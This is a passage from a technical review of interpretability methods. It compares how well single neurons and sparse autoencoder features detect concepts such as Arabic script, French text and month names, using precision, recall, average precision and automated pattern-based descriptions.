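The method works well for DNA because a reader can usually recognise a DNA string. With a vaguer concept, it may be impossible to tell whether a feature failed to respond or the description was too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* uses no description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, ask it to write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new passages activate the feature.

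The experiment covered 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether poor passages explained these failures, human raters compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples. The raters judged 79 percent of these passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate the feature. A feature can therefore be consistent wherever it is active and still be inactive on much of what it seems to detect.

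Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that became inactive when the passages were shortened. This may favour simple features. For a unit with a clear proxy, their method would usefully supplement the proxy, which can't test for forms of the concept that its author didn't think of.

### Two searches for a matching neuron

A precise feature would be less interesting if a single neuron already responded to the same text just as precisely. Bricken and colleagues first looked for Arabic text among each neuron's 20 most activating examples. Only one neuron had an Arabic example, and it had just one. Of its other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script.

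The 512 neurons have 10,240 top examples in total, 20 each. A random sample of that many tokens would include about 13 in Arabic script, so finding only one is good evidence that no neuron responds most strongly to Arabic. But a neuron could respond to Arabic reliably, though only moderately, and have its 20 strongest activations on a few unusual English passages. With the right threshold, such a neuron might be a decent Arabic detector, and this search would miss it.

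The researchers then looked for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with the Arabic feature's over about 40 million examples, a measure that covers the full range of activations. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. The same neuron had the highest correlation with the Hebrew feature, at just 0.1. For base64, the highest correlation was 0.18, and that neuron also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The neuron most correlated with the DNA feature was also mostly active on other things.

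However, this search looks for a neuron that resembles the learned feature, not the one that best detects Arabic script. The difference could matter because the feature covers only part of the script. For example, a text might contain 1,000 Arabic tokens, 500 of them the first parts of characters and 500 the last parts, with the feature active on all the last parts.

- Neuron A is active on the 500 first parts and nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, exactly like the feature's, but its correlation with the feature is about zero because the two are never active together.
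- Neuron B is active on 400 of the last parts and on 1,600 tokens of Russian and Korean. Its precision is only 0.20, but its correlation with the feature is about 0.40.

The search would return neuron B. Neuron A is invented, but the autoencoder learned a feature that is active on the first parts of Arabic characters, so a neuron like A is plausible.

Scoring all 512 neurons against the Arabic proxy at the feature's recall, as in the codebook comparison, would have been an easy way to search for the concept directly. Chance would hardly affect the result, because there are so few neurons and the 40-million-token text contains more than 50,000 Arabic tokens.

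The two searches support the researchers' more modest conclusion that the features don't simply copy single neurons. So does the Arabic feature's direction, in which 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude and the three largest are negative. Bricken and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the Arabic feature would be "effectively invisible" to someone who studied only neurons. Anthropic, the AI company where they did the work, says the same of most such features in its summary for general readers. This may well be true, but a search aimed at the concept would be better evidence for it.

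Some evidence from other models suggests that few features resemble a single neuron. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated the work on another one-layer model and reported his results in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. For 4 percent of his features, a single neuron explained the feature well. Another 4 percent took two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92 percent were spread over many. In a comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader cites a finding that 82 percent of Claude 3 Sonnet's features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. These figures also compare neurons with features, not concepts.

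### How much four easy cases can prove

Bricken and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" these features because they were easier to analyse. This doesn't undermine the claim that a sparse autoencoder can find a precise feature that no single neuron resembles, since one convincing example would be enough. But four chosen features out of 4,096 are no evidence of how common such features are. They could be among the most precise in the set, because a concept with its own alphabet is easy both for a small network to recognise and for a researcher to model.

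Detectors for single words can arise without a trained model. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled, many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The Arabic feature, by contrast, is interpretable and covers many different tokens.

To find out what a typical feature is like, the paper uses human ratings instead of proxies. One author rated 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The score, out of 14, reflected how specific his interpretation was and how well the examples fitted it. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he often couldn't guess what a neuron represented. This is much better evidence about typical features than the four case studies, although it comes from a single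 rater on the research team.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that recall is much worse for concepts that don't have their own alphabet. *Circuits Updates* (2024) notes that the likelihood-ratio proxies don't apply to more sophisticated concepts. The researchers instead had a version of Claude rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 passages. They did this for concepts such as brain science and transit infrastructure, whose features Templeton and colleagues had highlighted.

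These features were inactive throughout most of the passages that contained their concept, even those with the highest ratings. The brain science feature, for example, was inactive throughout a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system. Other features responded to more of the relevant passages but were sometimes less specific. The one that was active in the most brain science passages seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain.

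## Labelled datasets and other scores for a single neuron

Some text already comes with labels, such as parliamentary transcripts sorted by language or sentences in which linguists have marked every verb. Using such text can avoid many of the errors of a regular expression. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 concepts on labelled text in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted the hidden values of the MLP blocks as neurons. Pythia 410M, the model that Tamkin and colleagues started from, has 98,304 of these neurons, and the released codebook program leaves them out.

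### Where the labels come from

| Concept | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Natural language of a text | European Parliament proceedings, sorted by language |
| Programming language of a file | A program that recognises code, if it was over 90 percent confident |
| Part of speech, verb tense, grammatical role | A treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels |
| A person's occupation, gender or party | Wikidata, a public database of facts, matched to names in the text |
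| Mathematics, titles and abstracts in scientific papers | Regular expressions and a simple parser |
| Capital letters, digits, spaces | Regular expressions |

Several of these sources are also pattern proxies. That causes no problem for a concept such as "contains a digit", because the characters define it. The labels for people are less reliable, because when several people share a name, the method uses the one with the most complete Wikidata entry. A passage about a little-known namesake of a famous actor therefore gets the label "actor".

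A label for a whole text also doesn't show which tokens express the concept. When testing neurons for languages, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens. A neuron that responds only to French nouns could have a high average on French text, so they also recorded the activation on every token for the neurons they selected.

### A classifier with one neuron

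A sparse probe is a simple classifier that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, it comes down to one neuron and a threshold. For each concept and each layer, Gurnee and colleagues

1. kept the 1,024 neurons whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without the concept;
2. chose one of these neurons, using one of several selection methods;
3. fitted a logistic regression to that neuron's activations, which sets the threshold;
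4. computed F1 on held-out examples.

The method used to select neurons made little difference. Averaged over models and concepts, the best single neuron had an F1 between 0.82 and 0.83 with each of the five methods, including the plain difference between means. A randomly chosen neuron, as a baseline, scored 0.57. Selected sets of eight neurons scored about 0.9, compared with 0.76 for random sets of eight.

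These averages are slightly too high because the researchers picked the layer with the highest held-out F1 for each concept.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the rotation test. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, they compared the 50 best neurons for two-word phrases with the 50 best coordinates after mixing the neurons at random. The real neurons did better, which supports the view that hidden neurons have roles of their own, at least for these phrases.

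Classifiers trained on labelled text have a longer history in this field, usually with groups of neurons. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier using 400 of BERT's 9,984 layer-output coordinates predicted parts of speech with 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 96.0 percent using all of them. They use "selectivity" to describe the classifier rather than any one neuron, and define it as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task where each word has a random tag. Selectivity rose from 14 to 32 points with the smaller set, because a classifier with fewer neurons is less able to memorise words.

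### Neurons for one language

The clearest single neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* respond to the context of a whole passage, such as its language. One is active on French text and almost nothing else in the nine-language dataset. Another, in Pythia 1B, is active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. A regular expression for "return" could not make that distinction, because the word is spelled the same in other programming languages.

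The researchers tested whether the models use these neurons by fixing one neuron's activation at zero and measuring the prediction loss. In the 70M model, which has about 12,000 neurons, switching off the French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8 percent on average. In the 6.9B model, which has about 524,000, switching off a single neuron raised it by only 0.2 percent. The loss in other contexts barely changed. The larger model presumably has other neurons that carry much of the same information.

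Gurnee and colleagues still don't claim to have proved that these neurons respond to only one thing. The French neuron is also active on French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments. Whether these count as errors depends on what "French" and "code" mean. The parliamentary transcripts are similar in style and subject, so a neuron that separates the languages there might separate them less well in novels or text messages. A neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a random sample.

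### Neurons that look specific on a narrow dataset

A labelled dataset can make a neuron look far more specific than it is if the examples without the concept are too few or too similar. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. For each phrase, they used 2,000 passages ending in it, 4,000 with the same first word and a different second word, and 4,000 with a different first word. Many single neurons almost perfectly separated the passages ending in the phrase from the others.

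On a much wider range of text, the same neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. This could not be seen in the dataset, because every passage in it ended in a word pair containing "social" or "security". The model can still recognise "social security" by combining neurons. Adding the activations of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other text, because the unrelated phrases that activated each neuron were different.

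A similar problem occurred with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on the labelled dataset, but on ordinary papers less than half of its activity was on titles, and most of the rest was on section headings. Suppose a paper of 10,000 tokens has 15 in its title and 30 in its headings, and a neuron is active on all 45. Its precision as a title detector is 0.33. A dataset with 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 other tokens drawn at random would contain only about three heading tokens, so the neuron's precision would be 0.997.

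The remedy is to include examples that resemble the concept, but they have to be chosen carefully. If the dataset for "politician" contains politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well, and if it contains only names, so will a neuron that responds to anything political. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports, then looked at their average activation on each token in the vocabulary. Most responded to all words about the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

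Precision and recall can help diagnose such mismatches. High recall with low precision suggests the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. Low recall with high precision suggests it responds to something narrower. For example, one neuron in the 6.9B model was active on most verbs but not on passive ones, a distinction the label "verb" doesn't capture.

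### Average precision

F1 depends on one threshold. Average precision covers all of them by ranking the examples from the highest activation to the lowest. At each example with the concept, one computes the precision of the ranking down to that point, and then averages these values. Suppose a neuron ranks five tokens like this:

| Rank | Token | Month? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August | Yes | 1/1 |
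| 2 | Tuesday | No | |
| 3 | June | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | the | No | |
| 5 | April | Yes | 3/5 |

The average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.60)/3, or 0.76. This is also the area under the precision-recall curve when the curve is drawn in steps. Each month raises recall by one third, so it adds a strip one third wide and as high as the precision at that point.

Errors near the top of the ranking lower the average precision most. If "Tuesday" ranked above "August", the score would fall by 0.17, to 0.59. Moving "April" above "the" would raise it by only 0.05.

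Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used this score for an exhaustive search. They tested 1,641 concepts, each represented by 100 to 1,000 sentences with the concept and up to 1,000 without it. A unit's response to a sentence was its highest activation on any token. In GPT-2 large, they ranked 414,720 units for each concept and took the best unit's score.

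The concepts were word senses, such as "note" meaning a reminder. For 1,344 of them, the sentences without the concept didn't contain the word, so a unit that just detects "note" would have an average precision of 1 for any of its meanings. For the other 297, the sentences without the concept contained the word with a different meaning. In the language model RoBERTa large, most concepts in the easier first group had a unit with an average precision above 0.90, while scores in the harder second group varied widely and many concepts had no good unit.

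Luck cannot explain scores that high, because an unrelated unit has practically no chance of reaching 0.90 with at least 100 sentences of each kind. The difference between the two groups comes from the comparison sentences, and it suggests that many of the best units detected the word, or something close to it, rather than its meaning.

Suau and colleagues also provide evidence on which values to count as neurons. At a cutoff of 0.95, the hidden layers of GPT-2 large's MLP blocks detected more than ten times as many concepts as the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. An MLP block has only four times as many hidden values as outputs, which is too few to explain a tenfold difference. The released codebook program searches only the attention and MLP outputs. If Pythia 410M resembles GPT-2 in this respect, the codebook comparison probably missed most of the best neurons.

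### Ranking neurons on sixty questionnaire items

Harada and Hamada (2026) applied the same score to personality traits in *Psychological Concept Neurons*. Their labelled text was a questionnaire with 60 short statements, twelve for each of five traits such as extraversion. For each trait, they ranked the hidden MLP units of Llama 3 8B by how well each one separated that trait's statements from the other 48, and selected the top 1,000.

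With so few statements, many units will look selective by chance. The model has about 459,000 hidden MLP units. Even if none of them were related to a trait, about eight would rank six of the trait's twelve statements above all 48 others. Selecting the top 1,000 units also gives 1,000 results whether or not any of them are selective. Harada and Hamada tested their layer-wide classifiers on held-out statements, but they don't describe a similar test for the ranking of units. The selected units were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, which suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation.

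The researchers also report that the units for different traits overlapped much less than random sets would. This is partly a result of the method, because a unit that activates most strongly on the extraversion statements can't also activate most strongly on the agreeableness statements. Even unrelated units would therefore produce less overlap than independent random sets.

A unit could also represent the word the model is about to produce instead of the trait. Each statement came with an instruction to name the trait, and the researchers measured activations on the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

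Harada and Hamada then changed the activations of the top 30 percent of units for a trait. For some traits, this moved a classifier's reading to the intended trait in more than 80 percent of cases. The effect on the model's own answers was weaker, reaching roughly 50 percent at best, and close to zero when they changed units in a single layer. The results show that these large sets of units affect the model, but they are little evidence that any one unit detects a trait.

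### Different scores for the same unit

The choice of score can decide whether a unit counts as a detector. Gale and colleagues computed several scores for the same 5,210 units in the image classifier AlexNet. One unit seemed to detect Monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most were of Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarch pictures, so the unit's recall was 0.05 at the threshold that admits those 60 pictures. Its activation was zero on 72 of the Monarch pictures.

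To score this well, the unit only needs to respond very strongly to a few butterflies, perhaps those in a certain pose or with especially clear wing markings. The other 1,182 can be anywhere in the ranking.

Gale and colleagues also tested a version of the mean difference that divides by the sum of the two means, one for a class of pictures (μ₊) and one for all other pictures (μ₋):

(μ₊ − μ₋) / (μ₊ + μ₋)

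The butterfly unit scored 0.92, meaning its average activation was 24 times as high on Monarchs as on other pictures. But there were about 580 other pictures for every Monarch, so most of the pictures that strongly activated the unit could still show something else. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on this measure, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 pictures.

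Another score, informedness, is recall minus the false-positive rate. The butterfly unit reached 0.82 at its best threshold. A recall of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 0.12 would give that score, but the unit would then be active on about 1,170 Monarchs and 86,000 other pictures.

A stricter test counts how many pictures of a class rank above every picture of any other class. No unit ranked more than 8 percent of a class this high. The test is arguably too strict, since a single odd picture can ruin the score. Gale and colleagues suggest a more lenient standard, under which a detector must, at some threshold, have more hits than misses (recall above 0.5) and more hits than false alarms (precision above 0.5).

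An invented neuron for months shows how the scores differ. It takes four activation values in a text of 100,000 tokens:

| Activation | Months | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 20 | 98,737 |

The next table gives the neuron's scores in the full text and in a labelled sample where a fifth of the tokens are months, similar to many of the datasets Gurnee and colleagues used. The neuron behaves identically in both.

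| Score | Full text | Sample with 20% months |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at a recall of 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Precision at a recall of 0.7 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Precision at a recall of 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Average precision | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In the codebook comparison, this neuron could appear excellent, fair or useless, because the code's recall would determine which of the first three rows it gets. F1 and average precision don't depend on the code's recall. In the full text, both reasonably reflect that the neuron finds most months with a moderate number of false alarms, but in the sample they make it look almost perfect. These two scores and the correlation passed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks, but that doesn't make scores from texts with different base rates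 comparable.

Informedness ignores the base rate. Its best threshold in the full text is 1, where 86 percent of the active tokens are not months.

The correlation also depends on the size of the activations. If the neuron's values were 9, 4 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1, its correlation in the full text would rise from 0.58 to 0.69. The other scores would stay the same, because the ranking of the tokens by activation wouldn't change.

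### Neurons against learned features

Recent studies have used other scores to ask whether neurons are a worse unit than sparse autoencoder features. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared a unit's whole distribution of activations across concepts, such as the four subjects in a collection of news articles. With k concepts, their separability score for a unit is

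√( (H(mixture) − mean H) / log₂ k )

H measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, because mixing the distributions then adds no spread, and 1 if the distributions never overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, the average score over five datasets ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for neurons and from 0.43 to 0.71 for autoencoder features. An autoencoder with 65,000 features also scored higher than one with 16,000.

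Unlike precision at a single threshold, this score can be high for a neuron that takes low, middle and high values for different concepts. A high score therefore means that one can tell the concepts apart from the neuron's value, not that the neuron responds to only one of them.

Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept, a rule that may favour features over neurons. Suppose there are only two concepts, and a feature is active on half of the sports articles and no business articles. The formula would give it 0.56, but the rule gives it 1. A feature that is active on only one sports article in the whole dataset also gets a 1. Features are inactive most of the time, so many could benefit, especially in a large autoencoder with many rare features. Neurons probably benefit less, because in this study they are coordinates of the hidden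 state passed between layers, which are almost never exactly zero.

Single coordinates of the hidden state are also a weak baseline, because no nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Gurnee and colleagues don't call them neurons. The result is good evidence against interpreting them individually, but it doesn't show how features compare with hidden MLP neurons.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept from the model without harming the others. Features gave better results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons when the researchers weakened each activation according to how typical it was of the concept, but in only 19 of 40 when they switched the relevant units off completely.

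Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for hidden MLP neurons that recur in independently trained language models of up to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of models on about 10 million tokens and matched a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other if each one's activations correlated most strongly with the other's. The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective.

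However, the matched neurons are a minority, and their share shrinks as models grow. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by about 60 percent. A comparison based on the average neuron could therefore become less favourable to neurons in larger models, even if a search for the best neuron finds better detectors. Dravid and colleagues didn't compare the matched neurons with sparse autoencoder features.

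The type of concept probably matters too. Shabalin and Piotrowski's neurons did far worse than learned features on specific two-word phrases, and the phrase neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined were active on many unrelated phrases. Both results suggest that neurons detect rare, specific things poorly. Single hidden neurons did well on common contexts such as French text or Go code, but none of these studies tested whether learned features would do better.

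## Patterns written from a neuron's own activations

A researcher can also start with a unit instead of a concept, derive a pattern from the text that activates the unit, and test how well the pattern predicts the unit's activity on other text. Tamkin and colleagues derived such patterns by hand for codes. A program can both derive and test patterns for every neuron in a model, and it can find concepts that nobody would have thought to list.

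### Precision and recall trade places

This kind of test treats the pattern as the prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth, as Oikarinen and colleagues do in defining their scores. Precision and recall therefore swap. For example, the months neuron was active on 150 tokens, the pattern matched 200, and 120 tokens were in both groups. Its precision was 0.80 (120/150) and its recall 0.60 (120/200) when the pattern was the truth, but here the precision is 0.60 and the recall is 0.80.

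| Count | Value | If the pattern is the truth | If the neuron is the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of the 150 active tokens match | 0.80 | The neuron's precision | The pattern's recall |
| 120 of the 200 matches are active | 0.60 | The neuron's recall | The pattern's precision |

F1 stays the same, because it treats the two fractions alike.

Making a pattern too broad lowers the pattern's precision but can't lower the neuron's. For example, if adding the days of the week to the months pattern produces 100 new matches and the neuron is inactive on all of them, the pattern's precision falls from 0.60 to 0.40. A pattern that matches every token has perfect recall, but its precision is the share of tokens on which the neuron is active, here 0.0015.

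### Neuron to Graph

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built a pattern for each of the 18,432 hidden MLP neurons in a six-layer language model. The model's activation function discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, which tends to make single neurons easier to interpret. Building the patterns took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

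Each neuron's pattern was built from ten texts, chosen at random from the 20 training texts on which the neuron had its highest activations. One pattern is for a neuron that is active on "except" after certain words. The steps below use a similar example with invented numbers, in which the neuron's activation on "except" is 8 in the sentence "They said that everyone except Tom had left".

1. **Prune the text.** The program keeps only the most activating token and adds the preceding tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches half its original value. On "except" alone the activation is 1, and on "everyone except" it is 6, so pruning stops there.
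2. **Measure importance.** The program replaces each remaining context token with a meaningless padding token. A token's importance is 1 minus the ratio of the new activation to the old one. Without "everyone" the activation falls from 6 to 1, so the importance of "everyone" is 0.83.
3. **Vary the text.** DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, proposes substitutes for the important tokens. The program keeps those that leave at least half of the activation, perhaps "all" and "nobody" but not "chairs".
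4. **Merge the results.** The program combines all the examples into a graph of activating tokens and the contexts they need, with a wildcard wherever a token was unimportant.

The finished graph works much like the regular expression "(everyone|all|nobody) except".

Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on the other ten texts, counting a neuron as active if its activation was above half of its maximum in the training data. They compared the graphs with two simpler patterns. One matches any token that had activated the neuron before, in any context. The other matches such a token only if it follows the same five tokens as before.

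| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Token list: precision | Token list: recall | Phrase list: precision | Phrase list: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
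| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The graphs had the best F1 in every layer, but their F1 fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons that respond to more abstract things and need longer contexts. In an earlier paper, *N2G* (2023), they tested 50 random neurons per layer, and F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.42.

These scores are probably higher than the graphs would get on ordinary text, because the held-out texts also come from each neuron's top 20. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 of the 1,024 tokens in such a text, but on only one token in 10,000 in ordinary text. If false matches were equally common in both, the precision of a graph with the first layer's average scores would drop from 0.67 to about 0.04. False matches are probably rarer in ordinary text too, so the real drop should be smaller, but this test doesn't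 measure how much smaller.

The graphs are also useful for searching and comparing neurons. One neuron's graph had three unconnected parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase, which is a clear sign that the neuron is polysemantic. By comparing graphs, the researchers found 60 pairs of neurons with more than 90 percent overlap in both activating and context tokens.

A graph can only contain words that appeared in the examples or that DistilBERT proposed, so a graph for month names might miss one of the months. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an improved version of the method on autoencoder features because it needed little compute, but noted that it captures only very simple patterns. The quality of the graphs varies widely. Of the two examples printed in the paper, one had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the other had a precision of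 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

### Descriptions in ordinary English

A sentence can express a meaning that a list of tokens can't. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. They scored each description on ten passages, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random.

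This sampling hides descriptions that are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" still scores well, because five random passages are unlikely to contain the word. Oikarinen and colleagues used sanity checks to confirm the problem. Correlation passed the checks when they sampled text uniformly, but when half of the sample consisted of strong activations, adding random labels lowered the correlation for only 60 percent of units.

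Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron described as detecting days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300, a higher original score didn't predict a higher F1.

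### Patterns that can name a meaning

*Semantic Regexes*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to combine the structure of a regular expression with the expressive range of a sentence. Its pattern language has three basic components and several modifiers. The researchers developed it by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, and extending the language until it could describe every feature they had examined.

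| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol, an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme, any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field, a category of meaning | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context, a required subject | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state", but not "blue skies" |
| Question mark, an optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose", "a daisy" |

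Components written side by side have to match in that order, and a vertical bar between two components means that either may match.

One of the paper's examples is a politician's last name after a title, written as

`[:field political title:][:field last name:]`

This pattern matches "Senator Warren". It doesn't match "Warren spoke", which has no title, or "Professor Warren", whose title isn't political. Read strictly, it also doesn't match "Senator Elizabeth Warren", because a first name comes between the title and the surname. Adding `[:field first name:]?` between them would fix that. An ordinary regular expression would need long lists of titles and surnames, or it would have to accept any capitalised word after a title, such as "Hotel" in "President Hotel".

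However, the pattern doesn't mark which of its parts activates the feature. The feature is supposed to be active on the last name, but the match also includes the title, so a token-by-token score would count every "Senator" as a false match. The codebook program avoids this by counting only the start of the part in parentheses, but semantic regexes have no equivalent.

The language model GPT-4o mini writes the patterns. Its prompt contains a definition of the pattern language, four solved examples, and the ten passages that activate the feature most, each up to 32 tokens long. Marks surround tokens whose activation is more than 30 percent of the feature's maximum. The instructions tell the model to look first for an exact phrase, then for forms of one word, then for a shared meaning, and to add a context only if all the passages share a subject. The model should then give the fitting pattern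 that has the fewest components.

No simple program can decide whether "Warren" belongs to the field "last name", so GPT-4o mini also does the matching. It receives the pattern, the definition of the language and a batch of passages, and returns a judgment for each passage.

### How the patterns scored

The researchers tested 100 randomly selected features per layer from each of three sets of sparse autoencoder features, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. They compared semantic regexes with two kinds of English description, one written from a feature's top 20 examples and one from its top five. The results for GPT-2 Small were:

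| Score | What it tests | Semantic regex | English, 20 examples | English, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling activating passages from random ones | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | Telling correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | Whether ratings of the match rise with activation | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Purity | Average precision of those ratings | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
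| Clarity | Whether new text written from the pattern activates the feature | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Faithfulness | Whether amplifying the feature produces matching text | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

I think semantic regexes are roughly as accurate overall as the weaker English descriptions and somewhat less accurate than the better ones. The paper concludes that they are as accurate as natural language, which is fair for clarity, where they scored within two or three points of the better descriptions in all three sets. But they scored 5 to 7 points lower than the better descriptions on detection and 12 to 19 points lower on purity, where they were also worse than the weaker descriptions.

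Some of the shortfall could come from the judging model, which learned the notation from a short definition and a few examples. The paper reports that models sometimes misread a component. But the gap hardly changed when the researchers used the more capable GPT-4o for both writing and judging on 520 GPT-2 features. Purity rose to 0.74 for semantic regexes and 0.86 for the better English descriptions.

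Semantic regexes are shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for the better English descriptions. They are also more repeatable. When the researchers drew different activating examples for the same feature, they got an identical pattern 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent for one kind of English description and never for the other. About two-thirds of the time, then, drawing different examples changed at least the wording of the pattern.

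The notation also makes it easy to measure how complex a feature's pattern is. Across 1,000 features per layer, later layers had more components per pattern, fewer patterns with a single component, and more fields relative to word forms. This agrees with the falling scores of Foote and colleagues' graphs. However, some long patterns join unrelated items. One in the paper includes "by", "last", "then" and an arrow among its alternatives. If such features are more common in later layers, part of the increase in complexity comes from polysemantic features rather than more abstract concepts.

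In a user study, 24 AI experts from the researchers' organisation read descriptions of GPT-2 features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Semantic regexes led to average scores that were as high or higher for 9 of 12 features.

In the study, everyone who saw the semantic regex for times followed by "p.m." included "p.m." in what they wrote, while one person who read the English description wrote an evening time without it. But the pattern for days of the week led many people to write just "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The English description mentioned specific events and prompted longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

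The researchers hand-picked the 12 features from those whose descriptions were both accurate, and only about six people saw each description. The result therefore concerns how readable a good pattern is, and gives little evidence of how often the method produces one.

### Which units get a pattern

Automation can remove the bias that comes from writing patterns only for units that look interpretable. Foote and colleagues included every neuron, and *Semantic Regexes* sampled features at random for its accuracy tests. Huang and colleagues' precision of 0.64, by contrast, covers only the best-scoring descriptions, and the average description is probably less precise.

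The same method would allow a fairer comparison of neurons with codes. A researcher could sample 500 of each at random, use half of the text to generate a pattern for each one, and compare F1 on the other half. Each unit would be tested with its own pattern, whereas the neurons in the codebook comparison were tested with patterns designed for other units. None of these studies made such a comparison. Foote and colleagues tested only neurons, and *Semantic Regexes* tested only autoencoder features, although its method also works for neurons.

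This comparison would measure how simple a typical unit is to describe, not whether some neuron detects months. It would also need to account for how often each unit is active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that features active on a large share of tokens are trivial to describe. If a unit is active on half of all tokens, a pattern that matches every token has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

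### Errors of the judging model

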